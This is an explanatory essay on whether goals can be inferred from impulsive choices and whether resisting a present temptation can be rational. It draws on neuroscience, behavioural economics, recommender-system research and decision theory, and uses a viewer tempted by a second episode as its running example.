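Experienced utility isn't a measure of goals either. The mountaineer who refuses the cable car may expect a cold and miserable day and still want to reach the top on foot. A dopamine-depleted rat gets plenty of experienced utility from sugar dripped into its mouth, but it isn't aiming at anything. Kahneman's distinction gives us a reason to ask whether a tempted viewer will enjoy the second episode, but the viewer might enjoy it very much and still have had the goal of finishing the work.

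### One scale in the brain

To choose between an apple and an hour's sleep, an agent has to compare them. Many neuroscientists think the brain does this by converting every option into a single quantity. Berridge and Robinson mention proposals that dopamine serves as a "common neural currency" for food, drink, sex and drugs. Later work has concentrated on the front of the brain. In 2006 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad recorded from neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex of monkeys choosing between amounts of different juices. Some neurons fired in proportion to the value of the option the monkey chose, whichever juice it was.

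If people have such a signal, it might provide the common unit we lacked for comparing the viewer's utilities before and during temptation. At the start of the break, we could measure the signal for finishing the work. An hour later, we could measure the signal for watching the second episode and see which was stronger.

Fumagalli (2013), in *The futile search for true utility*, argues against basing decision theory on a neural or psychological notion of utility. Some researchers even say that particular brain areas literally compute utility, and urge economists to replace or supplement their own notion with one of these. Fumagalli distinguishes three notions of utility that people confuse in these debates, examines how we could define and measure each, and gives empirical and conceptual reasons to doubt that economists should make the change.

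In the monkey experiment, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad inferred how much each juice was worth to a monkey from its choices, then looked for neurons whose activity matched. If a signal counts as a measure of value only because it matches the monkey's choices, it can't be evidence that those choices misrepresent what the monkey values. We could look for a signal that matches pleasure instead, but animals can seek things without enjoying them, and the reverse, so a signal that tracks one may not track the other. Researchers have, for example, interpreted the same dopamine activity at various times as pleasure, as learning about rewards and as incentive salience.

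Measurements from different times are also hard to compare. Padoa-Schioppa later found that value neurons adjust to the range of values on offer, so the same firing rate can represent a large amount of juice in one session and a small amount in another. A viewer's brain might respond as strongly to a second episode during the break as it did to finishing the work that morning, even if the two aren't worth the same to the viewer.

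Even a signal with a fixed unit would not settle the dispute over goals. Suppose a scan showed that the craving for a second episode had outweighed the wish to work by 10 to 9, as in the earlier example. Someone who thinks strength of desire determines what an agent wants would take this as confirmation of that view. Watson could accept the measurement and reply that it describes what moved the viewer, which he already distinguishes from what the viewer valued.

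## Whether an observer can recover endorsed goals from impulsive behaviour

Most people who want to know someone's goals must infer them from what the person does. A pension provider, for example, sees who joined the savings plan, and a video service sees who pressed play. An observer who wants to serve the goals a person would endorse has to separate them from impulses and mistakes. Philosophers dispute whether endorsement should decide which goals to serve, but anyone who thinks people sometimes act against what they want faces much the same problem.

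### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone cannot solve it. They describe a person by two components. The reward *R* assigns a number to each action in each situation, according to how much the person wants it. The planner *p* turns the reward into a policy π, which fixes what the person does in every situation:

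*p*(*R*) = π

The planner *p* contains all of the person's skill, biases and lapses. An observer who knows the person's whole policy π still has to work out both *p* and the reward *R*. Observation doesn't rule out any reward, because a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs π is compatible with all of them.

Here are four ways to explain a viewer who watches a second episode every afternoon, with illustrative rewards:

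| Planner | Reward for stopping | Reward for watching |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the action with the highest reward | 0 | 1 |
| Picks the action with the lowest reward | 0 | −1 |
| Presses play whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 |
| Picks the highest, but a craving adds 3 to watching | 9 | 7 |

The perfect planner at the top has the trivial utility function, which rewards whatever the agent does. The perverse planner below it is Rubinstein and Salant's consistent minimiser, and the planner that always presses play is a reflex. Only the bottom row resembles how we would normally describe a viewer who regrets the second episode. We can extend all four to cover everything the viewer will ever do, so watching for longer won't eliminate any of them.

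Asking the viewer doesn't solve the problem either, because answering a question is also behaviour. If the viewer says "I wish I had stopped", someone who believes in the perverse planner can reply that this remark, too, states the opposite of what the viewer wants.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post about this result, compares the situation with two theories in physics that make exactly the same predictions. The difference between the theories hardly matters, because we could use either one to predict what will happen. With preferences, the difference matters a great deal. If watching has a reward of 1, a helpful friend should put on the next episode, and if it has a reward of −1, the friend should hide the remote. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem showing that, whatever the friend decides, some reward that fits the viewer's behaviour would make the loss at least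 half as large as the worst loss possible.

### Why the simplest explanation is no help

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this rule doesn't exclude the perverse planner, even though it looks contrived. Like Kosoy, they measure complexity by the length of the shortest program.

Suppose the shortest program for the viewer's whole policy has 10,000 characters. If a planner and a reward fit the viewer, applying the planner to the reward gives the policy and takes only a short extra instruction, so the pair can't be much shorter than 10,000 characters. We can make the reflex explanation by adding a few characters to the policy's program that tell it to ignore the reward. The perfect planner and the perverse one need only a few more characters. All three explanations are therefore about as simple as any explanation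 of the viewer could be.

We can't use simplicity to tell a sensible explanation from its opposite either. If we reverse the sign of every reward in the bottom row and make the planner negate each reward, the viewer behaves exactly as before. The program is only a few characters longer, but it now describes someone who hates finishing work.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a sensible explanation is more complex than the three crude ones, because it has to include the exact strength of every bias. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would need figures for both. The policy doesn't determine these figures, because people disagree about which choices are errors. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about Allais's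 gambles, the respondents disagreed about what was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

This last step is a conjecture, since nobody has a formal definition of a sensible explanation. The argument about the crude explanations also requires a reasonable programming language, since program lengths vary between languages. But the conclusion that simplicity is no reason to prefer an explanation to its opposite requires only a language that can reverse a sign with little extra code, as any ordinary language can.

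### Assumptions that do help

To get any further, an observer has to assume something about the planner or the reward that no observation could establish. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption. Researchers who program computers to infer people's goals often assume that people choose better options more often, but make random slips. The formula is the one MacDermott and colleagues used for the mouse and the cheese. If the viewer watches on nine afternoons out of ten, and we set β to 1, then:

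utility of watching − utility of stopping = log(0.9 / 0.1) ≈ 2.2

The formula works well for someone who occasionally presses the wrong button. But if a viewer gives in to the impulse to watch a second episode nearly every day, an observer using the formula will conclude that the viewer strongly wants to watch it, and that the one afternoon of restraint was a mistake.

Other researchers assume a particular bias, such as giving too little weight to the future, and estimate its strength together with the person's preferences. The same nine afternoons can then be consistent with a viewer who cares more about the work. This is an improvement if people have the assumed bias. If the viewer stays for the second episode because the work is pointless, the method will overstate how much they care about it.

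Looking inside the agent can also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine that Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand. Only one unlikely pair of cards would beat her, but Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls. She may want Bob's money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have inferred from his confidence that he will. If we could inspect how she decides, we could check whether she uses her cards or Bob's confidence. We would still have to work out which parts of her brain represent the cards, since they aren't labelled.

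People routinely judge each other's goals and lapses, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions they didn't get from observation alone. These assumptions explain how people can make such judgments in daily life, but they can still be a poor guide to what someone else wants. In Knobe's examples, people decided whether a craving belonged to an addict's true self based partly on their own opinion of heroin.

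### What savings plans show about mistaken choices

Economists need such assumptions too, but they also have evidence about when choices are least reliable. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) defines "normative preferences" as those that represent a person's true interests, and describes five conditions under which choices are a poor guide to them. A person's interests and endorsed goals can differ, since people sometimes knowingly pursue what is bad for them, but the same conditions make both harder to infer from choices.

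Passive choices may not reveal what people want. Four American companies changed whether new employees joined the retirement savings plan by default. When employees had to sign up, 25% to 43% were in the plan six months after joining the company. When the company enrolled them automatically and let them opt out, 86% to 96% were. Many employees had probably just put off the decision. If both figures reflected what employees wanted, the change of default would have to have made about half the workforce want to save.

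Complexity has a similar effect. Participation was 1.5 to 2 percentage points lower for every ten extra funds on a plan's menu. When two firms let employees join by accepting a preset savings rate and investment mix, participation rose by 10 to 22 percentage points.

Lack of experience matters because people learn mostly from what happens to them, and they retire too rarely to learn from practice. When Enron and two other companies collapsed, their employees lost retirement savings held in company shares, but workers elsewhere did little to reduce their own holdings. Marketing also matters. Funds that track the same index of American shares charge fees that differ by a factor of about ten, and better service doesn't explain the gap.

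The viewer's case falls under the remaining condition, choice over time. Beshears and colleagues use the model of weak self-control that Gruber and Köszegi applied to smokers. In this model, people make a plan and abandon it when the time comes to act.

Beshears and colleagues discuss six methods for inferring normative preferences from such choices. One is to estimate a model that includes the bias, then remove the bias. Suppose an investment costs 4 now and returns 6 a period later, and the person halves the weight of everything that isn't immediate. To this person the investment is worth −4 + 3 = −1, so they don't invest. Without the halving, it is worth −4 + 6 = 2, so they ought to. The data can show that the person halves future costs and benefits, but not whether this is a flaw or a taste, so the economist has to assume that it is a flaw.

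Another method is to make people decide. When a company required new employees to say yes or no to the savings plan, enrolment was between the levels under the two defaults, slightly closer to the level under automatic enrolment. Requiring a choice removes the effect of doing nothing, but it wouldn't help with a viewer who presses play.

We can also give more weight to the choices of experienced people. New credit card holders pay four times as much in fees as people who have had a card for at least four years, and paying a fee makes someone a third less likely to pay it again the next month, so the early fees were evidently mistakes. Averaging many people's choices works if their errors cancel out, but not if most of them err in the same direction. Surveyed workers, for example, believed on average that their own employer's shares were less risky than a diversified fund.

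The last two methods use what people say and what well-informed people choose. Among American smokers, 70% said they wanted to quit, and 41% had stopped for at least a day in the past year while trying to. Giving people a little information often doesn't change what they choose. Explaining in a survey how to get free money from an employer's matching contributions didn't persuade employees to join the plan.

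These methods can disagree, and they do so where impulses are strongest. Someone who has smoked for thirty years may say they want to quit, even though their behaviour, after so much experience, still suggests that they want to smoke. What people say can also be unreliable. At one company, two thirds of the employees surveyed said they saved too little. A third of these planned to save more within two months, but almost none did.

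Beshears and colleagues suggest that governments should give advice only when the various measures tend to agree, and should leave people free to ignore it. That is reasonable for retirement savings, where most of the measures support saving more. The measures agree much less in the case of a viewer who watches two episodes every day for years and regrets it every evening.

### Keeping only what no choice contradicts

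Bernheim and Rangel's method avoids deciding between conflicting choices. It counts one option as better only if the person never chooses the other when both are available. They divide every choice into the objects on offer and the "ancillary conditions", such as the time of day or the position of food on a counter. The conditions can affect what people choose, but the observer treats them as irrelevant to how good the objects are.

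Suppose our viewer can stop, watch a new episode or watch a repeat. We vary whether they choose before or after the first episode.

| On offer | Chosen before the first episode | Chosen after the first episode |
|---|---|---|
| Stop, new episode | Stop | New episode |
| Stop, repeat | Stop | Stop |
| New episode, repeat | New episode | New episode |
| All three | Stop | New episode |

The viewer never picks the repeat, so stopping and watching the new episode are both better than the repeat, but we can't tell which of those two is better. A video service that automatically plays repeats is therefore serving this viewer badly, but we don't know whether one that plays new episodes is.

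Bernheim and Rangel allow the observer to discard some choices as suspect. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) explains that these are choices made when something impairs a person's ability to pay attention, process information or do what they want to do. If we discard the choices the viewer made after the first episode, stopping ranks above watching the new episode. But the craving kept the viewer from doing what they wanted only if they wanted to stop. An observer who thinks the viewer wanted to watch could instead discard the earlier choices, because the viewer hadn't yet seen how the first episode ended, and watching would then rank above stopping. In this case, the observer needs to know what the viewer wants before deciding which choices to discard.

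*A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (Fumagalli 2025) describes a stricter test that Bernheim proposed later. Under this test, a choice is a mistake only if the person misunderstands the options, given the information available to them, and would otherwise have chosen differently. A viewer who presses play because they overlooked the word "repeat" on the screen has made a mistake, but a viewer with a craving who knows exactly what the next episode offers and the downsides of watching it has not. This test is much harder to abuse, but it leaves most cases of temptation undecided.

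Even so, an incomplete answer can be useful. Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler asked some students to choose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. They gave other students the mug and asked how much they would sell it for. The median value was $3.12 for the students who chose and $7.12 for those who sold. If one person valued the mug at both figures, depending on how we asked, we could still say that $2 would be a good price for that person to buy it at and $10 a bad one. We would be unsure only about prices between the two valuations.

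### The rational agent inside the person

Many behavioural economists try to settle the doubtful cases too, by reconstructing what a person would have preferred without errors of reasoning. This procedure is known as preference purification. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler apply it to a cafeteria where customers tend to take whatever food is most prominent. The director has to put something at the front, and Sunstein and Thaler want the choice to make customers better off by their own judgement. They count a decision as bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

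Infante and colleagues object that this assumes a rational agent inside each person, with coherent preferences that ordinary psychology prevents it from acting on. They see no evidence for such an agent. As Kahneman argued, rational choices need a psychological explanation as much as irrational ones do, so we can't treat psychology merely as interference.

They test the idea by imagining an ordinary customer, Joe, and a version of him called SuperReasoner, who has perfect attention, memory, intelligence and self-control. Joe takes whichever of cream cake and fruit is at the front of the counter. SuperReasoner feels the same inclinations as Joe, but knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much more enjoyable the cake would be. These facts needn't settle which is better for him overall. If reasoning doesn't settle it either, he makes no error by taking whichever is at the front.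 Joe's choices would then depend on the counter's layout just as much after his errors were removed.

A defender could require SuperReasoner to settle on one ranking. Infante and colleagues reply that he might have to make it up, and that it would be hard to call an invented ranking something Joe preferred all along. Their example is Leonard Savage, who helped found modern decision theory and at first made the inconsistent choices in a version of Allais's problem. Savage redescribed the gambles as tickets in a single lottery, consulted his taste again, and reversed one of his preferences. He felt that he had corrected an error, but reversing the other preference instead would have made him just as consistent.

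Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. When companies sell identical energy under confusing tariffs, for example, we can assume that customers would rather pay less. They also accept that an economist may adjust inconsistent data to fit a model, as long as the economist doesn't claim to have discovered what the person really wanted. A model of unemployment needs a similar adjustment when it has to assign one home to a person who has two.

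The snack experiment in Amsterdam supports those who doubt that an observer can recover endorsed goals, since an employee's hunger on the day of choosing doesn't show whether an apple or a chocolate bar is the right snack for next week. Their argument is less convincing for people who have plans and regrets. Hausman describes someone who cares about their health but goes on sugar binges and regrets them immediately afterwards. He thinks we can tell that this person would prefer fruit to cake if they were rational, without supposing that there is another agent inside them.

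Beck (2022), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, turns this reply into a definition. A person's purified preferences are those of an imaginary version of the person whose attitudes fit together, and who otherwise differs from the real one as little as possible. Beck takes the rules for fitting together from Broome. One rule is that someone who intends an end must also intend any means they believe is necessary and up to them. Hausman's eater intends to stay healthy and believes this requires choosing fruit, but intends to eat cake. Replacing the intention to eat cake with an intention to eat fruit removes the conflict. The definition concerns only how attitudes relate to each other, so it doesn't assume that a rational process produced them.

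But we could also remove the conflict with a different single change, deleting the intention to stay healthy, which leaves a coherent person who prefers cake. Beck admits that several coherent versions of someone may be equally close to the real one, and proposes to break the tie with common knowledge about what is good for people, such as that health usually is. This works for Beck's purpose, since Beck treats preferences only as evidence of welfare, but it doesn't tell us what the person's goal is. If someone is torn between health and cake, knowing that health is good for people gives us reason to hope they choose it, but no reason to conclude that they have already chosen it.

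Beck also grants that eating the next piece of cake might strengthen the preference for cake until no conflict is left. The eater would then already be their own closest coherent version, and their purified preference would be for cake. Someone who gave in often enough to stop caring about their health would no longer need correcting.

Fumagalli defends a more modest standard than Sunstein and Thaler's. Informed preferences are ones people can form from accurate information and considered judgement. They needn't be complete or perfectly consistent, so forming them doesn't require a SuperReasoner. If someone makes a few circular choices, we can often rely on their other choices, and experiments have found that people are willing to correct the circular ones once they notice them. To find out whether someone understood a choice, we can ask them factual questions about it or track whether they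 looked at all the options. Fumagalli argues that satisfying informed preferences makes people better off, and notes that people who act on them tend to achieve their own aims better than people who act on muddled or uninformed preferences.

This is a good answer when the problem is ignorance. But the viewer is well informed both before and after the first episode, and has a consistent ranking each time. Only the requirement of considered judgement could exclude the tempted ranking, and an observer who sees only the viewer's choices can't tell which ones reflect considered judgement.

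Mark Fabian and Malte Dold (2025) propose using "agentic preferences", which are meant to be psychologically realistic and steadier than the preferences people show from one situation to the next. When a cafeteria moves the cake, a customer's steadier commitments probably stay the same, so we can use them to judge whether the move was an improvement. These commitments are less useful for judging a change that also affects them. If a city replaces most of its roads with railways, its residents may come to value a different way of life, and we would have to decide whether to judge the change by their old commitments or their new ones.

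### What a feed learns from clicks

Companies that run social media and video feeds infer what people want from their behaviour, on a far larger scale than any economist does. Their systems predict what each user will click on, watch or share, and show more of it. According to *Recognising the importance of preference change*, systems that also used people's ratings have widely fallen out of favour because they predicted behaviour less well. That reason is sensible if the aim is to predict what people will do, but a low rating for something a person clicked on may be the only sign that they regret the click, and a system chosen for how well it predicts clicks will tend to ignore that sign.

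A feed can also change the preferences it measures. Someone who watches one angry video gets more of them, may come to like them, and then clicks on them more often. Armstrong and Mindermann describe the same problem with manipulative advertisements, where a system could get people to buy a product and then infer from the sales that they really like it.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, 2022) models a platform whose only goal is its users' happiness but which can observe only their engagement. Each user has an impulsive system that can keep them scrolling and a second system that pursues lasting value and can decide to stay away from the platform altogether.

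As a simplified example, suppose the first item a user sees is worth 5 to them on reflection, and each further item reduces that value by 1 because it wastes their time. After each item, the user views another on impulse with probability *p*, so they see *p*/(1 − *p*) further items on average.

| Chance of being carried on | Average items per visit | Value of the visit on reflection |
|---|---|---|
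| 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 80% | 5 | 1 |
| 90% | 10 | −4 |

As the items become harder to resist, visits get longer and the user gets less out of them. At 90%, a user who foresees what will happen doesn't open the app at all. The platform's figures would therefore rise steadily and then collapse, which matches how people often use an app more and more and then delete it. Longer visits aren't always a bad sign, though. If each further item were worth 1 instead of −1, a visit of five items would be worth 9, but the platform would record the same five items in both cases.

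In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Smitha Milli and colleagues compared what people engage with to what they say they want. They asked Twitter users about posts that the site's engagement-based ranking had selected for them, and about the most recent posts from accounts they followed. The ranking favoured emotional posts and posts hostile to the other political side, which users said made them feel worse about that side. Users did not prefer the political posts it selected.

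This is direct evidence that engagement can misrepresent what people want to see, at least in politics. But it doesn't show that platforms should simply do as users say. When Milli and colleagues instead ranked posts by users' stated preferences, people saw less anger and hostility, but they may also have seen more of what they already agreed with. Someone might sincerely rate an opponent's argument as unwelcome and still be glad a week later to have read it.

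*System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal et al., 2024) looks for better evidence of what users value in the timing of their return visits. It assumes that the pull of an enjoyable but worthless item fades quickly, while an item of real value makes a user more likely to return for a long time afterwards. The paper proves that, under this assumption, a platform can separate the two effects using the timing of visits, and shows that the method works on simulated users. The method should work well for a viewer who binges on a series one night and then avoids the app for a month, but it would work badly for Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who has been returning to his drug for years.

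## Whether it can be rational to act against a present impulse

A video service has to guess a viewer's preferences from clicks. The viewer may know in advance how they will rank the options before and after the first episode, but they still have to decide which ranking to act on.

### Two decisions in one coffee break

*Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* presents the coffee break as a decision tree, a diagram that branches wherever the agent has a choice. At the first branching point, the viewer can skip television or watch an episode. If they watch, they reach a second when the episode ends, where they can stop or watch another.

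As before, the viewer's favourite outcome is one episode at the first point, two at the second, and one again afterwards.

Decision theorists distinguish three ways of making a series of choices when an agent's preferences will change partway through. A naive agent takes the most attractive option at each point without allowing for the coming change. A sophisticated agent predicts their later choices and takes them into account when making earlier ones. A resolute agent adopts the plan they like best at the outset and carries it out.

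| | Episodes watched | Rank before the break | Rank after the first episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Two | Last | First |
| Sophisticated | None | Second | Last |
| Resolute | One | First | Second |

The sophisticated viewer reasons backwards. They predict that after one episode they will prefer a second and watch it, so their choice at the start is between none and two. They prefer none, so they watch nothing, although throughout the afternoon they would rather watch one episode than none. Thoma compares skipping the first episode to paying for a commitment device that a viewer who could stop after one episode would not need.

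This reasoning assumes that the viewer is certain to give in. Martin Peterson and Peter Vallentyne, whose proposal Pettigrew describes in a review of *Self-Control, Decision Theory, and Rationality*, would have the viewer use probabilities instead. In the earlier illustration, the viewer before the break had a utility of 1 for one episode, 0.7 for none and 0 for two. If *p* is the chance that they will stop after one, then starting to watch has an expected utility of:

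*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*

The viewer should start watching if *p*, the probability that they will stop after the first episode, is above 0.7. Someone who stops on eight afternoons out of ten should watch the first episode, but someone who stops on only six should not.

A person might leave the television off because they predict that they would keep watching once it was on. White (2020), in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, defends relying on such predictions on the grounds that imperfect agents have a responsibility to manage their predictable failings. White accepts some truth in the objection that this can look like an evasion, because the person would be free to stop watching. Leaving the television off seems responsible, but telling a colleague not to expect a report because one will probably watch television instead does not.

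### Why resisting looks irrational

Instrumental rationality means choosing well given one's own ends, whatever they are. Decision theorists usually judge a choice by the agent's preferences between outcomes at the time of choice. By that standard, a viewer who stops after one episode when they would prefer to watch another is irrational. In *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, Andreou describes the resulting problem that committing to an option seems redundant if we prefer it anyway and irrational if we don't.

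The puzzle arises only if the preference itself changes. A viewer who merely feels a strong urge to keep watching can stop without acting against any preference, and so can the viewer in Gul and Pesendorfer's model who resists temptation. The hard case is a viewer who, when the first episode ends, prefers watching two to watching one and has only an earlier resolution to weigh against that preference.

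### Judging the procedure instead of the act

The philosopher David Gauthier argued in 1994 that we should assess ways of deliberating instead of single acts. On his view, an act is rational if it follows from the way of deliberating that best serves the agent's preferences, even if another act would serve them better at the time.

Gauthier's argument starts from two farmers described by David Hume. Farmer A's crop ripens first, so B could help A now and A could help B later. Each farmer would most like to receive help without giving any, but would rather exchange help than harvest alone. Once B has helped, A has nothing to gain by returning the favour. B foresees this and doesn't help, so both harvest alone. If A could sincerely assure B of help in return, both would do better. Gauthier therefore thinks A should keep an assurance as long as keeping it leaves A better off than never having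 given it.

The same rule can apply to resolutions. Without a resolution, the viewer would have expected to give in and keep watching after the first episode, so they would have watched nothing. Even after the first episode, they prefer watching one to watching none. Keeping the resolution is therefore better than never having made it, and under the rule they should stop.

Thoma replies that the farmers' preferences stay the same throughout, so we can use them to judge any rule the farmers might follow, but the viewer's preferences change. Before the break, Gauthier's rule is the best one by the viewer's own standard. After the first episode, the viewer would rather follow a rule that allowed two. If present preferences are the standard for judging acts, they are also the standard for judging rules.

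Gauthier pointed out in 1997 that a tempted viewer usually still prefers to watch only one episode tomorrow. Given a choice between always resisting and always giving in, they would choose always to resist. But Thoma observes that they would rather give in today and resist on every other day. A viewer who treats similar afternoons alike can't adopt that policy, but instrumental rationality doesn't require treating them alike.

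The viewer may have reason to doubt that they would stick to the third policy. Pettigrew describes an argument by Arif Ahmed that resisting today is evidence that the viewer will also resist in future. Suppose the second episode is worth 4 more to the tempted viewer than stopping, and that stopping on each of the next hundred afternoons is worth 1 to them now. If stopping today is a sign that they are 5 percentage points more likely to stop on each of those afternoons, it brings good news worth:

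100 × 0.05 × 1 = 5

Evidential decision theory, which judges acts by what they are evidence for, recommends stopping, because 5 is more than 4. Causal decision theory, which judges acts only by what they bring about, recommends watching unless stopping today would make the viewer more likely to stop later, which Ahmed thinks is less plausible.

Ahmed's argument can persuade someone who is tempted every day, but it doesn't apply to a temptation that will never return. Even when it works, it gives that person a present preference for stopping, so it doesn't show that acting against a present preference can be rational.

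Holton, in *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, considers a smoker who believes that refusing this cigarette means quitting for good and that smoking it means never quitting. Both beliefs are doubtful, because the first refusal may be easier than those in the following weeks, and many people quit only after several attempts.

### Cooperating with oneself

Edward McClennen defends resolute choice by comparing how the viewer ranks the outcomes at different times. Before the break, after the first episode and at the end of the afternoon, the viewer ranks watching one episode above watching none. A resolution that leads to one episode is therefore better by all three rankings than the sophisticated viewer's choice of none. McClennen suggests that a person's earlier and later stages have the same kind of reason to cooperate as two people who both stand to gain.

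Thoma argues that whether this works depends on what the stages are. If they are separate agents, the later one never agreed to the resolution. It is like farmer A, who returns from a break to find that farmer B has harvested the rest of A's field without being asked. It might be nice of A to return the favour, but A isn't irrational to refuse.

If the stages are the same agent, that agent has changed their mind. Suppose B helps A and then takes such a dislike to A that B would rather harvest alone. It would be bizarre for A to insist on helping. In the same way, a viewer who no longer wants to stop seems to have no reason to carry out a bargain to satisfy their earlier preferences.

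Gold (2021), in *Guard against temptation*, distinguishes the stages of a person, each existing at a particular time, from the person who lasts through them all. Members of a team can ask "What should we do?" and then do their part, instead of each asking "What should I do?" Gold thinks a viewer tempted to watch a second episode can likewise ask what would be best for the person over time and do their part in that plan. The earlier stage works out the plan, as a football coach might, and the later stage only has to remember it. If the viewer identifies with the person over time, stopping is rational even after they have reconsidered whether to watch the second episode.

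Resisting a present impulse can take more than caring about one's future. Passing an exam, for example, may require a minimum number of evenings of study. A student who cares equally about every stage of their life may still skip tonight's work if they expect to study too few evenings to pass anyway. A student who thinks of their present and future selves as a team looks for a plan that includes enough evenings, and then does tonight's share.

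Gold accepts that a viewer who asks only "What should I do now?" can also be instrumentally rational in pressing play. The stage and the person have different ends, and instrumental reasoning can't begin until it is settled whose ends count. The account therefore explains how resisting can be rational, but it needs further argument to show that the viewer ought to resist. An impulse that changes the viewer's ranking gives the present stage a goal but doesn't change the person's goal.

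Pettigrew suggests a stronger requirement, modelled on an activist group whose members take turns to lead. The leader may give extra weight to their own preferences but must give some weight to everyone else's. If the viewer's present stage is like that leader, its preference for a second episode may be outweighed by the preferences of all the other stages. But adding up these preferences would again require a common unit that gambles don't provide.

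### Plans and regret

Bratman (2005), in *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*, discusses someone who enjoys wine with dinner but wants to work afterwards, and so adopts a policy of drinking only one glass. Halfway through dinner, they value having a second glass just this once above stopping at one, but they still prefer a pattern of one glass to a pattern of two.

Bratman argues that plans and policies help make someone a single agent over time, because they organise what the person thinks and does over long periods. The wish for a second glass organises only the present moment, so the policy has a better claim to represent where the drinker stands. This resembles the endorsement view, except that the policy's authority comes from its role in the person's life instead of from their approval.

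Bratman also argues that plans should be fairly stable. People have limited time to think and need to coordinate with others, so it makes sense to keep to a plan by default. But a plan normally rests on an evaluation of the options, so a new evaluation should normally override it. Always putting the old plan first would be "policy worship". The second glass is different because the drinker knows they will regret drinking it and will be glad if they stop. Bratman thinks planning agents normally identify with how they will see things later, so expecting to regret an act can undermine a present evaluation in its favour.

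This gives a sensible answer in the epidural case. If the woman doesn't expect to regret asking for one, the argument gives her no reason to keep her resolution.

Thoma argues against McClennen that instrumental rationality can't require an agent to serve past or future preferences they are indifferent to. If the viewer cared enough about those preferences, they would already rank stopping first. The same objection applies to future regret, which some people don't care about. Bratman can reply that an agent's present point of view includes their policies as well as their ranking of the options in front of them. This is a good reply, but it means the momentary ranking is no longer the only standard.

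### Leaving the question closed

Holton thinks a resolution can work by keeping the agent from reconsidering what to do. He uses "resolution" to mean an intention meant to stand firm against desires the agent expects to have. Someone shows weakness of will if those desires lead them to revise the resolution unreasonably. But giving up a resolution can be reasonable. For example, a person who resolves to go without water for two days just to see what it feels like may sensibly drink after one day.

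Holton imagines a young, healthy smoker who has good reason to give up soon, though today's cigarette will do her hardly any harm. Smoking it is reasonable if she has resolved to stop next week, but seems unreasonable if she has resolved to stop today. Only her resolution seems to explain the difference, but people can't normally give themselves a reason to do something just by intending to do it.

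Holton's solution is to distinguish reconsidering a resolution from revising it. The resolution gives the smoker a strong reason not to reconsider when a craving prompts her to. If she does reconsider, the resolution is only one consideration among many, and she may rationally decide to smoke. In his lecture notes *Strength of Will*, Holton (2009) adds that it is irrational to reconsider, conclude that one should revise, and then not revise. It isn't irrational to avoid reconsidering, even if doing so would have led to a different decision.

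The notes illustrate this with a ship under attack from somewhere within a 30-degree arc. The captain could work out the attacker's exact position and fire one missile, but more attacks are coming, so the captain decides to fire a barrage across the whole arc and turns to other things. Reopening that decision later would defeat its purpose of saving time.

The viewer has less to gain from not reconsidering. Pettigrew credits Kenny Easwaran and Reuben Stern with the point that reopening a question may have almost no downside and can even relieve boredom. Gold adds that as soon as the viewer remembers resolving not to watch a second episode, they can infer that their judgement has probably shifted in favour of watching it, which makes the question hard to leave closed.

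It is also unclear why a resolution should survive temptation. In Holton's later account, a resolution combines an intention to act with a second intention about the first. *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016) objects that temptation can undermine the second intention as easily as the first. *Resolution and Resolve* (2023) suggests that extra reasons for the second intention may not help because temptation makes the reasons for giving in especially vivid.

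A judgement made under temptation can also be a sensible response to new information. In *A Higher-Order Approach to Diachronic Continence*, Rioux asks whether keeping a resolution can still be rational in such cases, and draws on higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how well one is judging. For example, a viewer may discover that the first episode ends on a cliffhanger, which is a reason to watch the second. If they also know that they tend to overrate cliffhangers for about ten minutes, they have a reason to distrust their new judgement while still accepting that the cliffhanger counts in favour of watching.

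### Preferences that go round in a circle

Some failures of self-control don't require a strong impulse or a change of preference. In another of Warren Quinn's examples, a "self-torturer" wears a device that delivers an electric shock, at first too weak to feel. *Instrumental rationality and proceeding acceptably over time* (Andreou, 2023) discusses a version in which the wearer gets $100,000 each time they raise the voltage by an amount they can barely notice, if at all. Each increase seems worth the money. After enough of them, the wearer is in agony and would give back all the money to return to the start.

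Their preferences are circular, because they prefer each setting to the one just below it but prefer the lowest setting to the highest. Whichever setting they choose, they will prefer another, so they can't choose the best one.

Andreou's solution is to consider how people classify options as well as how they compare them. The wearer may regard the lowest settings as merely satisfactory, some middle ones as great and the highest as terrible. Andreou holds that when no option is best, a rational agent must end up with one that clearly belongs to the top category available, so the wearer should stop at a setting that is clearly great, even though they would prefer the next one up.

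An evening of short videos can have the same structure. Watching one more takes almost no time away from work, but watching sixty more takes the whole evening. Williamson (2024), in *Managing Temptation*, describes Andreou's view that some poor self-control is more like micromanagement than a takeover by a foreign force. On this view, the viewer can waste the evening without any unusual craving, by deciding about each video separately.

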